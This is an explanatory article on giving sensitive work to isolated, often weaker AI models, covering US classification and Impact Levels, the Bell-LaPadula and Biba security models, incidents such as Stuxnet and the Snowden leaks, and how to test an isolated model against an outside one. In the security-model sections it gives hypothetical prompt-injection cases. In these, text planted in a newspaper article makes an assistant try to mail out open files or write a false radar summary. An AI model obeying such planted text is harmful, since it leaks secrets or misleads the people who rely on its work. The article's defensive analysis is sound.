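# Giving the most sensitive work to isolated, weaker AI models: how to set the tiers, label the data and judge the risk

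## What tiered deployment is, and why sensitive work can end up with weaker models

Tiered deployment means running AI models in several separate environments, or tiers, and choosing the tier for each piece of work by how sensitive its data is. Each tier has its own rules on data, models, tools and monitoring. Ordinary work usually goes to the strongest commercial models, which run in large shared data centres. The most secret work stays on machines that outsiders cannot reach, where the models are often older or smaller, or lack tools such as web search. The US military has published unusually detailed rules for sorting work this way, but a law firm with case files or a bank with due diligence memos faces much the same choice.

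In a US military office, the AI system that staff use might depend on how sensitive their work is. A clerk answering a public enquiry about visiting hours drafts the reply with a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, in a commercial cloud. A second clerk summarising a personnel file uses a restricted cloud for government customers, because the file contains a home address and medical details. An analyst reading a secret report on a foreign radar site may only use a model on a network with no path to the public internet. This is an isolated model, which runs on a local machine or a separate network so that its data cannot reach the internet or an outside vendor. If the system has no connection at all to outside networks, engineers call the separation an air gap.

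The analyst probably has the hardest job of the three, but she may have to do it with the weakest model. The capability gap is the measured difference in results, on the same tasks, between her tier and the best tier available elsewhere.

### Sensitivity, stakes and difficulty

Rules that sort work into tiers tend to treat three properties as one. Sensitivity is the harm a data leak would cause. Stakes are the harm a wrong answer would cause. Difficulty is the skill the task requires. A task can be high on one and low on another, as these invented examples show.

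| Task | Sensitivity | Stakes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about visiting hours | Low | Low | Low |
| Check the doses in a public first-aid leaflet | Low | High | Moderate |
| Compose a fiendish crossword for the staff magazine | Low | Low | High |
| Alphabetise the guest list for a secret meeting | High | Low | Low |
| Judge from a secret report whether a radar site is active | High | High | High |

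If sensitivity alone determines which model is used, a sensitive guest list and a sensitive radar report go to the same isolated model. A weak model can manage the guest list, but missing a detail in the radar report could put an aircrew in danger. A first-aid leaflet goes to the best model only because disclosing it would do no harm. The risk that a patient might take the wrong dose is not considered.

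How much this matters depends on an organisation's mix of work. Using a weaker isolated model does little harm if most of the secret tasks are clerical. But if secret tasks also tend to be difficult, which seems likely in intelligence analysis, the organisation ends up using its weakest model for the work where mistakes do the most harm.

### US classification levels and Impact Levels

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels for classified information in the United States, based on the harm to national security that one could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The levels reflect only how sensitive the information is, so a Top Secret document may be trivial to summarise.

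Controlled unclassified information ranks below these levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency's security guide, *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), describes it as government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. *DoD IL4*, a compliance page from the software vendor Salesforce, lists personal and health data as examples, so the personnel file belongs in this category.

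Information is classified in two ways. In original classification, an official decides for the first time that a piece of information needs protection. People who later write documents from that information carry out derivative classification, marking each new document according to the labels on its sources or the guides that cover them. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, reports that in 2004 the Department of Defense had 1,059 officials with authority to classify originally and more than 1.8 million people with clearances who could classify derivatively. The department estimated that it made 63.8 million classification decisions in fiscal years 2000 to 2004, less than 1 percent of them original. GAO doubted the accuracy of the department's totals, but the error would have to be very large for original decisions to outnumber derivative ones.

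The figures are old, but language models make derivative classification more important. The executive order applies it to people who reproduce, extract or summarise classified information, which are the tasks offices most want an AI assistant to do. Nearly every answer the analyst's assistant writes about the radar report will need a label, and under the order an identifiable person should apply it.

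The Department of Defense sorts cloud data by Impact Level (IL). DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) lists levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and goes no higher than Secret. *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, a May 2026 report in the trade outlet DefenseScoop, describes IL7 as the most stringent level, for top secret and other highly sensitive information.

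| Level | Data | Typical cloud |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-risk unclassified data | Commercial, reached over the internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Mainly government customers and their contractors |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | Federal government or defence only |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated hardware, reached over secret networks |
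| IL7 | Top secret and other highly restricted data | Outside the two DISA guides |

Vendors design their services around these levels. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, is approved for IL2 in its ordinary US regions, IL4 and IL5 in a separate GovCloud, and IL6 in a Secret Region.

An Impact Level differs slightly from a classification level. DISA's provider guide defines it by the sensitivity of the information combined with the potential impact of losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a single number covers leaks, tampering and outages. In security work, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data. A model can still misunderstand an unaltered report. Approval at IL6 is evidence about the safety of the hosting, and gives the analyst no reason to trust the model's judgement of the radar site.

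### No reading up, no writing down

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a mathematical report for the research organisation MITRE, gives the classic account of how information may move between levels. *Multilevel Security* (Anderson, 2008) traces the model to US Air Force worries about mainframe computers that many users shared, and reduces it to two rules. In the notation used here, levels run from 0 for unclassified to 3 for top secret, L(p) is the level of a program and L(f) is the level of a file.

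- No reading up: the program may read the file only if L(f) ≤ L(p).
- No writing down: the program may write to the file only if L(f) ≥ L(p).

Suppose the analyst's assistant runs at Secret, so L(p) = 2. She asks it to combine the radar report with a newspaper article and a top secret annex, and then to email a paragraph to the press office. The assistant can open the report (2 ≤ 2) and the article (0 ≤ 2), but not the annex (3 > 2). It can save its summary in a secret folder. It could also save a copy in a top secret folder, but could not read that copy back. The system blocks the email because the press office's inbox is at level 0, even if the paragraph contains only information from the newspaper.

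According to Anderson, Bell and LaPadula included that last refusal because they feared malicious code. Someone without a clearance might plant a Trojan, a program with a hidden purpose, where a cleared user would run it. The Trojan could then read secrets and copy them to a lower level where its author could read them. An AI assistant is open to a similar trick without any malicious code. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a document so that a model reading it follows the attacker's instructions. The newspaper article, for example, might contain an instruction to mail out everything the assistant has open. The second rule would block this even if the assistant tried to comply, because the operating system or the network enforces the rule.

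Offices need to release some material, so most systems include what Anderson calls a trusted subject, a person or program with permission to check material and move it to a lower level. Systems also need a way to label mixtures, and often use the high-water mark rule, which gives a mixture the highest label of any of its parts.

Under the second rule, a web search counts as writing down because it sends words from the analyst's network to a public server. A request to a frontier model in a vendor's cloud also counts, since the prompt may contain the secret. Data can in principle move in the other direction, and Anderson describes paired systems in which a one-way pump continually copies data from the lower level to the higher. The two rules therefore allow an organisation to copy a frontier model onto a secret network, but not to send a secret prompt to the vendor's cloud.

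Intelligence agencies restrict secrets by need to know as well as by level, so two people with the same clearance see different files. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gives the example of an Iraq analyst who has no need to read reports from agents in China. An assistant trained on all of an agency's files could answer her questions about both countries. The remedy German describes is to keep secrets out of the model's training data and let it look things up in a library restricted to what that analyst may see.

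### Where the capability gap comes from

New models reach restricted tiers late because someone has to approve them. Under DISA's provider guide, the agency first assesses the vendor's service and grants a provisional authorisation, and then the official responsible for the particular system accepts the remaining risk. Delays occur even in unclassified work. In June 2026, OpenAI expected to launch ChatGPT in early July on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for sensitive unclassified tasks (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), though testing may not account for the whole delay. xAI's Grok joined at the same time, and Google's Gemini was already there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise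 genAI portal*).

Vendors' control of their models is another obstacle. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run it on their own machines. Some developers publish the weights, and these models are called open-weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access instead, so an organisation that wants one of these models on an isolated network needs a host that both the vendor and the security authorities will accept. German writes that Anthropic's Claude reached classified US networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and AWS, which operated the secure software and the cloud. Unlike a defence department, a clinic with one server generally cannot arrange this, so it must pick an open-weight model small enough to run on that server.

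Hardware limits larger organisations too. At IL6, all infrastructure must be dedicated and separate from the provider's other systems, so a secret network cannot use idle chips in the commercial cloud when demand rises. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) describes an early attempt to get around this problem. Microsoft spent 18 months putting a model based on GPT-4 into an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The service went live in May 2024, 14 months after the public began using GPT-4 in March 2023, and the agencies still had to test and accredit it.

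Microsoft called that model static, meaning that it could read users' files but did not learn from them. This was deliberate, to keep secrets out of the model. A static model is not necessarily old, but models on isolated networks become outdated because staff have to bring in each new version by hand, check it and often put it through approval again. Meanwhile, the models outside keep improving, and a commercial cloud vendor can replace a model for every customer overnight.

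Missing tools can make a tier less useful even when its models are current. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed US official said in September 2026 that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of a programming interface to GenAI.mil, of agents (models that carry out several steps on their own) and of any connection to the inbox. The twelvefold difference is one person's impression, with no list of tasks to support it. The complaint about agents is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's statement, in DefenseScoop, that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them on the platform by May. Perhaps the two meant different things by an agent, or perhaps this official lacked access that others had. Either way, the portal already offered Gemini,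 ChatGPT and Grok, so a shortage of good models is an unlikely explanation.

This kind of weakness is usually an unintended effect of the rules. Neither the executive order nor DISA's guides call for a less capable model, and DISA expects the infrastructure of an IL6 service to be an exact or close copy of the vendor's commercial offering. Tools are a partial exception. A security officer may deliberately remove web search or email because data could leak through them, and accept that the system will be less useful.

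The size of the gap also varies widely from place to place, and in the United States narrowing it is a political goal. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a presidential directive on the subject in June. A month earlier, eight companies had signed agreements to deploy frontier AI at IL6 and IL7, though DefenseScoop could not establish how many of them already had authorisation. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that users of Maven, a military system from Palantir, had newer versions of ChatGPT, preferred them to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than either. Michael's department was in litigation with Anthropic at the time, and Vincent's report of the remarks includes no test results, so the ranking deserves some caution. It is easier to accept that recent commercial models are being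 used in classified work. Some staff with secret clearances may now have better AI than colleagues whose most sensitive material is personnel files.

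## Stating which threats isolation stops and which it leaves

Compared with doing the same work in a vendor's ordinary commercial cloud, isolation reduces the threats that depend on an outside network connection. Staff, files and the model's own mistakes can do harm without one, so those threats remain and sometimes grow.

### Threats that need a connection

A commercial cloud vendor holds a copy of each prompt sent to a model on its machines, at least briefly. An employee might read the copy, a court might order the vendor to hand it over, or a thief might steal it along with other customers' prompts. If the model runs where the vendor cannot reach it, the vendor never gets a copy. For a law firm or a clinic, this is probably the main reason to buy a local server.

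Even in a secret cloud, the hosting company may operate the hardware, so the organisation still relies on outsiders, though they are a smaller, vetted group. It also relies on whoever made the equipment. In *Defending a New Domain*, Lynn (2010), then US deputy defense secretary, warned that attackers can insert rogue code into software during development and hide backdoors in computer chips, and that such tampering is almost impossible to detect. An isolated model's weights, software and chips usually all come from elsewhere. A backdoor would have difficulty sending data out of an isolated network, but it could still corrupt the model's results.

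Isolation also makes interception harder. Prompts to a commercial cloud cross the public internet, usually encrypted, while those typed into a single air-gapped machine never leave the room. An isolated network that joins many buildings is more exposed than a single machine. Takai and Ferguson told the Senate in their *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011) that SIPRNet, the US Defense Department's secret network, linked about 2,000 of the department's locations. Every connection was physically protected and encrypted, because keeping a network off the internet does not protect the cables between bases.

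Isolation stops an outside intruder from logging in from abroad with a stolen password. The intruder has to find a person or an object that will cross the gap instead. That is slow and expensive enough to deter most criminals, but it is less likely to deter intelligence agencies, which have more patience.

Isolation prevents some losses of service but can worsen others. An isolated model keeps working when the internet fails or the vendor has an outage. But it runs on a fixed set of machines with few spares, and only staff with the right clearance can repair them. Users also still depend on the vendor's goodwill. The Pentagon's plan to move its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October 2026 shows that users can lose a model even on a secret network. An open-weight model is harder to take away once users have downloaded it.

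### Files carried across the gap

Without a one-way link, staff have to carry in software updates, maps and news as well as new models, so they use removable drives every day.

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malicious program, Agent.btz, copied itself onto a US Central Command network and, Lynn writes, spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. In *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, a Defense Department news report, he said, "We did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," and explained that someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one.

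Isolation did not keep the program out, but it may have limited the damage. Lynn says the program created a foothold from which data could travel to servers under foreign control, but does not say that any did. Getting stolen files out of a network with no outside connection would probably have required another drive.

Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* records disagreement about this. If the doubters are right, the incident is more worrying for ordinary organisations, because it shows that a secret network can catch a common infection by accident. The department's response, Operation Buckshot Yankee, did not depend on who was responsible. It made security training and software patches mandatory and sped up the installation of its Host Based Security System, which monitors and controls individual workstations.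 The department also created US Cyber Command, which began work in 2010.

Stuxnet, a self-copying program discovered in 2010, did more damage. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where industrial controllers ran the centrifuges. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, attributes it mainly to the United States and Israel. The security company Symantec suggests in its *Stuxnet Dossier* that a contractor or insider brought the program in on a removable drive, perhaps unknowingly, but labels this scenario speculation. An analysis quoted by Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, concludes that contractors carried it past the guards without realising it.

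Symantec had firmer evidence about how Stuxnet spread. Each copy kept a record of the computers it had infected, so the researchers could trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. That pattern fits an attack through suppliers. One of the flaws Stuxnet used to move between computers was two years old, and late patching is a common problem on isolated machines.

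The attackers expected the key computers to be offline, so they built everything the sabotage required into the program and did not need a connection out of the plant. An attacker can sabotage an isolated network just by getting a file in, without having to get data out as a spy would.

At a 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Fully Operational* (2026), the journalist Kim Zetter explained how Stuxnet then damaged the centrifuges. The first version recorded normal readings for 30 days. It then closed the exit valves on some centrifuges for two hours, or until the pressure inside reached five times its normal level. Meanwhile, it replayed the old readings on the engineers' screens and disabled the safety system that should have shut the machines down. A second version changed the centrifuges' speed and hid the change in the same way. According to Aanonsen, the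 plant's managers blamed human error. The attack destroyed an estimated 1,000 or more centrifuges.

In August 2010 Microsoft patched the flaw that had let Stuxnet spread from removable drives. Later that month Symantec stopped seeing reports of new infections from Iran, and inferred that the country had blocked connections to the attackers' servers. Less is publicly known about what changed inside Natanz. Aanonsen cites scholars who say that Iran's security services came to prioritise cyber defence and cyberattacks of their own.

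Files carried into an isolated system are more dangerous when it runs a language model, because a file can then do harm without containing a program. A newspaper article with a prompt injection is only text, and virus scanners aren't designed to detect it.

### People who already have access

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US army intelligence analyst, copied classified files from SIPRNet onto a compact disc. WikiLeaks published thousands of documents on the war in Afghanistan that July, then 400,000 reports from Iraq and a long series of diplomatic cables. Manning did not have to break in because she was an authorized user of SIPRNet, which had between 400,000 and 500,000 users in the Defense Department alone, all with secret clearances.

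Takai and Ferguson said a major cause was the large amount of data available with little or no access control. The department had made the network open on purpose. According to Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011), it wanted officers to be able to download data and pass it quickly to other networks and allies, and it accepted the risk.

The department also had a tool, the Host Based Security System, that could disable removable media and might have stopped the copying. Installation had begun in 2008, but Takai and Ferguson did not expect the system to cover all of SIPRNet until June 2011.

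The Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011) reported that the department afterwards disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet terminals. Takai and Ferguson said that about 12 percent of machines could still do it, under strict controls such as kiosks where two people had to be present. The department also began issuing smart cards to 500,000 users to identify who was requesting which data. The two officials warned that the cards would be of limited help, because a system can keep a financial analyst away from intelligence files, but an intelligence analyst needs enormous amounts of data to do the job.

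Edward Snowden, a contract systems administrator at the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, had even wider access. He removed more than 1.5 million classified documents, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The review is hostile to Snowden, and its staff interviewed neither him nor his colleagues, so its account of his motives deserves caution, but its description of his methods draws on the NSA's forensic work.

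Snowden began mass downloads in July 2012 with two free tools, wget and DownThemAll, which were already on the network for administrators to use. He wrote simple scripts to collect numbered web pages in order. He then used his administrator privileges to copy from colleagues' drives, and obtained several colleagues' login credentials. A fellow administrator asked about the amount of storage he was using but accepted his explanation. The transfers set off no alarm because moving large numbers of files was part of his job.

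The committee judged that a few simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took, including a rule that two people must take part in any transfer to removable media. The Defense Department had such controls on SIPRNet by March 2011, more than a year before his downloads began, but the NSA, which is part of the department, learned the need for them only from its own leak. The NSA then drew up a list of improvements called Secure the Net. Many were incomplete in July 2014, and four were still unfinished in August 2016.

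Isolation does not stop an insider with a valid login, and it can increase the risk if an organisation pools its secrets behind the barrier and relaxes the controls inside. An AI assistant that can search every file on the network could add to the problem, because an insider could ask it for the kind of material Snowden needed scripts to collect. But the assistant can also log each question, and sudden questions about hundreds of unrelated subjects may be easier to notice than a bulk file transfer.

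### The cost of keeping information apart

SIPRNet was so open in 2010 partly because US agencies had failed to share important information about the hijackers before the attacks of September 2001, as the 9/11 Commission found in its 2004 report. The CIA knew by January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, had a US visa, but the FBI only began looking for him in late August 2001, less than three weeks before the attacks. The commission observed that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. Better sharing would have given investigators more time, though nobody can show that it would have prevented the attacks.

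Takai and Ferguson told the Senate that efforts to close these gaps had made sensitive data more vulnerable. They wanted tighter security without a return to "pre-9/11 stovepipes", the closed channels in which each agency had kept its own information. Still, Serbu reported for Federal News Network that the State Department's cables had come off SIPRNet. This protected them from another leaker like Manning, but also kept them from military analysts who might have needed them.

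Isolated models have the same problem. A model can connect two facts only if it has access to both, and an agency that divides its files among several closed systems may put the two facts in different systems. A model in either system would then miss the connection, even if it were as capable as any on the market.

### Why keeping a secret does not keep it correct

The Bell and LaPadula rules stop secrets from flowing down to people without clearance. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report by Ken Biba, pointed out that information also has to remain valid, and that the existing rules did not address who might alter it.

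Biba's answer was to give programs and files a second level, for how far people can trust them. Write I(p) for the integrity level of a program and I(f) for that of a file, with higher numbers for more trustworthy material. Biba offered several policies. The one that lasted, as Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, explains, is strict integrity, a mirror image of the secrecy rules:

- No reading down: the program may read the file only if I(f) ≥ I(p).
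- No writing up: the program may write to the file only if I(f) ≤ I(p).

Suppose the radar analyst's assistant works at level 2 on both scales, and the newspaper article is at 0 on both. The secrecy rules let the assistant read the article, which contains a planted instruction to describe the radar as switched off. The assistant follows the instruction and saves a false summary in a secret folder. This leaks no secret and breaks no secrecy rule, but an aircrew may rely on the summary. Strict integrity would have prevented this by barring the assistant from opening the article.

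Ray (2018), in lecture notes on access control, shows why one label can't serve for both secrecy and integrity, and proposes independent labels instead. If L is the shared level, then for p to read f, the secrecy rule requires L(f) ≤ L(p) and the integrity rule requires L(f) ≥ L(p). Both hold only when L(f) = L(p), so no information can move between levels. Separate labels also allow for the fact that secrecy and reliability vary independently, since a secret document may be an unreliable rumour and a public tide table may be highly accurate.

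Strict integrity would also make the assistant much less useful, because it could not read the newspapers that analysts need. Biba's low-water mark policy instead lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's integrity level to that of the least trustworthy file it has read. After opening the article, the assistant would fall to level 0 and could no longer write to a file that people treat as reliable. The analyst would still get her summary, with a warning that she should check it.

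Neither policy makes an answer true. Biba defined integrity as adherence to a code of behaviour, whatever the quality of that code, and assumed that someone had already established that the program worked properly. Nobody can yet do that for a language model across all the questions an analyst might ask. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University course slides, adds that a program has to read a secret before it can leak it, but can introduce bad information without reading anything. A model does this when it invents a date.

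The risk of a wrong answer therefore rises if the isolated tier has a worse model, worse tools or worse evidence than the best tier elsewhere, and stays the same if all three match.

### Whether a weaker model is safer near secrets

Some security officers may see an advantage in a weaker model because it can do less with what it reads. A strong model controlled by an attacker or used by a dishonest employee might work out a secret from scattered clues or find an overlooked route off the network. A weak one would probably fail at both. Stuxnet supports this view to some extent, since attacks of that kind need skill. Symantec estimated that it might have taken five to ten core developers six months to build.

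A weak model's work may also be easier to check. Staff are likely to give it small tasks, such as pulling the dates out of a report, and a person can compare a list of dates with the original in minutes. One faulty inference in ten persuasive pages from a strong model could be much harder to find.

These are reasonable points, but Snowden's case is strong evidence against the first. His download tools had no intelligence, but they could copy a vast number of files because he had access to those files. A weak model with the same access could do similar damage by following one crude instruction. If the model is also easier to fool with planted text, which an organisation can measure, an attacker is more likely to get it to follow that instruction.

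The argument about checking only works for some tasks. An analyst can easily spot a wrong date by comparing it with the original, but she can only discover that a summary omits a crucial sentence by reading the whole report, and then the model has saved her no time. A weaker model is likely to make more such omissions, and its prose can be just as fluent as a stronger model's.

An organisation can get most of the safety benefit of a weaker model by giving a capable one fewer permissions. The model might see only the files for the current task, have no means of sending messages and need a person's approval before it changes anything. These limits reduce the harm it can do without making it worse at reading a radar report. However, a capable model may find a gap in them that a weak one would miss. It makes sense to avoid that risk by using a small model for narrow clerical tasks that it already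 does well. For difficult work, a capable model with tight permissions is the better choice, because a weaker one would make more errors.

| Threat | Effect of isolation | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor access or breach | Lowers | The vendor holds no copy of the prompts; tampering before delivery remains possible |
| Interception | Lowers | Data stays off the public internet; links between sites still need encryption |
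| Outside intruder | Lowers | Remote login is impossible; the attacker needs a person or object to cross the gap |
| Insider | Leaves; raises if the tier pools secrets behind weak internal controls | Staff have valid logins and can carry data out |
| Malicious files carried in | Leaves; raises if hand-carried drives are common or patches arrive late | Sabotage needs no route out, though theft does |
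| Wrong answer | Leaves; raises if the model, tools or evidence are worse | Secrecy rules do not test whether content is correct |
| Loss of service | Lowers for internet and vendor outages; raises for local faults | The tier runs independently, with less spare hardware and fewer people to repair it |

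## Testing the isolated model before giving it sensitive work

An organisation can find out whether its isolated tier makes wrong answers more likely by testing the model before staff rely on it. Developers publish benchmark scores, but few of the standard questions in a benchmark resemble a clinic's letters or an analyst's reports. A test built from the tier's own work is more informative and can be quite small.

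### Building the test set

Suppose a clinic wants a model on its own server to summarise hospital discharge letters. Staff start by drawing 200 letters at random from the past year. If they picked letters by hand, they would probably favour tidy or memorable ones, and the results would not predict everyday performance. They can add letters about rare but dangerous cases, such as patients on blood thinners, if they report the results for those separately.

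Comparing the isolated model with the best outside model is harder, because sending the letters to a vendor would disclose the information that the isolated server is meant to protect. The clinic needs to use letters it has permission to release, or synthetic ones about invented patients, that match the originals in length, layout and medical complexity. Deleting the names from real letters isn't enough, since a rare disease and an admission date can together identify someone. An intelligence office could use declassified reports, though an outside model may have been trained on them and so do unusually well.

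Synthetic letters also tend to be too easy, because they lack the private abbreviations, bad scans and contradictions found in real ones. The clinic can check for this by running the isolated model on both sets. If the model makes serious errors on 12 percent of the synthetic letters and 13 percent of the real ones, the synthetic letters are a fair substitute. If it makes serious errors on 25 percent of the real ones, the synthetic letters are too easy, and the comparison with the outside model probably understates the gap between the two models.

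A good model can score badly if its settings are chosen carelessly. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests leading AI models, guarded against this when testing an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings. It used a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake was lowering the results. The prompt also affected performance, with mathematics scores 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

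The clinic should likewise test the exact version it plans to install, on the hardware it plans to use. A small server may need a more heavily compressed model than CAISI's did, and the developer's published scores would then be a poor guide to how well it performs.

Before anyone sees a summary, the clinicians should agree on what counts as an error and how bad each kind is. A clumsy sentence might be minor, a missing follow-up appointment serious and a wrong dose critical. Without these severity levels, a model that writes awkwardly could get the same score as one that endangers patients. The graders shouldn't know which model wrote which summary, and two of them should independently grade some of the same summaries to see how often they agree.

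### A worked example with 200 letters

Suppose the clinic runs both models on 200 synthetic letters, at first without any tools. The isolated model makes a serious or critical error on 24 of them and the outside model on 10. Since both models summarised the same letters, the clinic can also count the letters on which both made such an error.

| | Outside model correct | Outside model in error | Total |
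|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolated model correct** | 172 | 4 | 176 |
| **Isolated model in error** | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| **Total** | 190 | 10 | 200 |

Only the letters that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the gap. Here, n is the number of letters, b is the number that only the isolated model got wrong, and c is the number that only the outside model got wrong.

- Gap: d = (b − c)/n = (18 − 4)/200 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.
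- Standard error: √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(22 − 0.98)/200 ≈ 0.023.
- 95 percent confidence interval: 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.023, or about 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points.

If the clinic repeated the test many times with fresh letters, about 95 percent of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so the isolated model is very probably worse, but the clinic can't tell whether it is slightly or much worse. With the same error rates on only 50 letters, the interval would run from about −2 to 16 points, and the clinic could not rule out that the models were equally good.

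Measuring rare errors takes far more letters. If the isolated model gets no doses wrong in 200 letters, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, because a model with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of making no such error in 200 letters (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a clinic that handles 10,000 letters a year, that rate would mean 150 wrong doses a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 letters with no wrong doses. Few clinics can grade that many, so a person should keep checking doses even if the test finds no errors.

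Models can also give different answers to the same letter on different days. Running each letter several times would show how much the answers vary, but counting five runs of one letter as five separate letters would make the interval too narrow.

### Separating the model from its tools

Staff will use the model with the tools their tier provides, so the clinic should repeat the test with those tools. Suppose the isolated server can search the patient's earlier records, while the outside service can also look up drugs in a current database and check its own work in several steps. It would then be useful to test the outside model with only the isolated server's tools, again on synthetic letters and records.

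| Set-up | Letters with a serious or critical error, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Isolated model with the isolated tier's tools | 22 |
| Outside model with the isolated tier's tools | 8 |
| Outside model with the outside tier's tools | 4 |

The full gap is 18 letters, or 9 points. A better model would fix 14 of those letters and better tools the other 4, so the clinic should look for a better model first. If the middle figure had been 20, a copy of the drug database on the server would have helped far more than a new model.

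This kind of test could help explain the US official's anecdote that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems. Timing the same tasks, first with plain chat and then with agents, would show how much of the difference is due to the missing agents. The timing would have to include correcting the output, since a fast draft with many errors may save no time.

### How quickly new models reach secret US networks

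The United States has moved quickly from a single isolated model to several, but has published much more about delivery dates than about performance. When Microsoft's air-gapped service opened in May 2024, an executive told Manson that no major language model had run fully apart from the internet before, and that about 10,000 people could in theory use this one. It arrived 14 months after the public version of GPT-4, but the gap in performance was probably smaller than that delay suggests, because OpenAI's best public model at the start of May 2024 was still a version of GPT-4.

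In a January 2026 memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" (Department of War, 2026). He told its chief AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models in future.

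The same memo makes careful testing harder. Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not behave as intended. His worry about old models is reasonable, since slow approval can leave analysts working with a poor model. But an office that starts designing its test on the day a model comes out will struggle to finish within 30 days. If it already has a test set and agreed grades, it can run the new model overnight and spend the rest of the month studying the errors.

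Agreements with eight companies in May 2026 widened the choice of suppliers for IL6 and IL7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop reported that only Anthropic, of the original partners in GenAI.mil, had models in classified work at that point. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called it irresponsible to rely on any one partner and said the new agreements included open-source and proprietary models. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* noted that nobody had said when the models would be available on classified networks. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, expected more models on GenAI.mil within a few months and wanted to extend the platform to IL6 and IL7.

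Michael told Vincent and other reporters that by September about 90 percent of the classified work that had used Anthropic's models, including all the work on Maven, had moved to other vendors. He gave no error rates, and his remark that Maven's users had "newer versions" of ChatGPT is too vague to show whether the department met its 30-day target.

ChatGPT's slow arrival on GenAI.mil is not a fair test of the target either, because adding a new vendor probably takes longer than updating a product the department has already approved. A better measure would be the number of days between each new version's public release and its first use at IL6. The department could publish that figure without revealing anything secret.

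Having several vendors' models on one secret network also makes testing easier. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that users could compare the models' responses, accuracy and speed directly. They could do this with real secret reports, because nothing would have to leave the network. The office would need substitute reports only to compare these models with ones outside the network.

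### How far open-weight models trail

For clinics, law firms and small agencies, the gap depends on open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured in days how far these models lag behind proprietary ones. He took an open-weight model's score on an index combining many benchmarks and found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An organisation that is not allowed to use Chinese models would therefore be roughly three months further behind.

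Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models had trailed the proprietary frontier by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, a difference in scores similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had reached the level of the proprietary frontier in the spring. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the cybersecurity scores are based on only a few tests.

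| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general index, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
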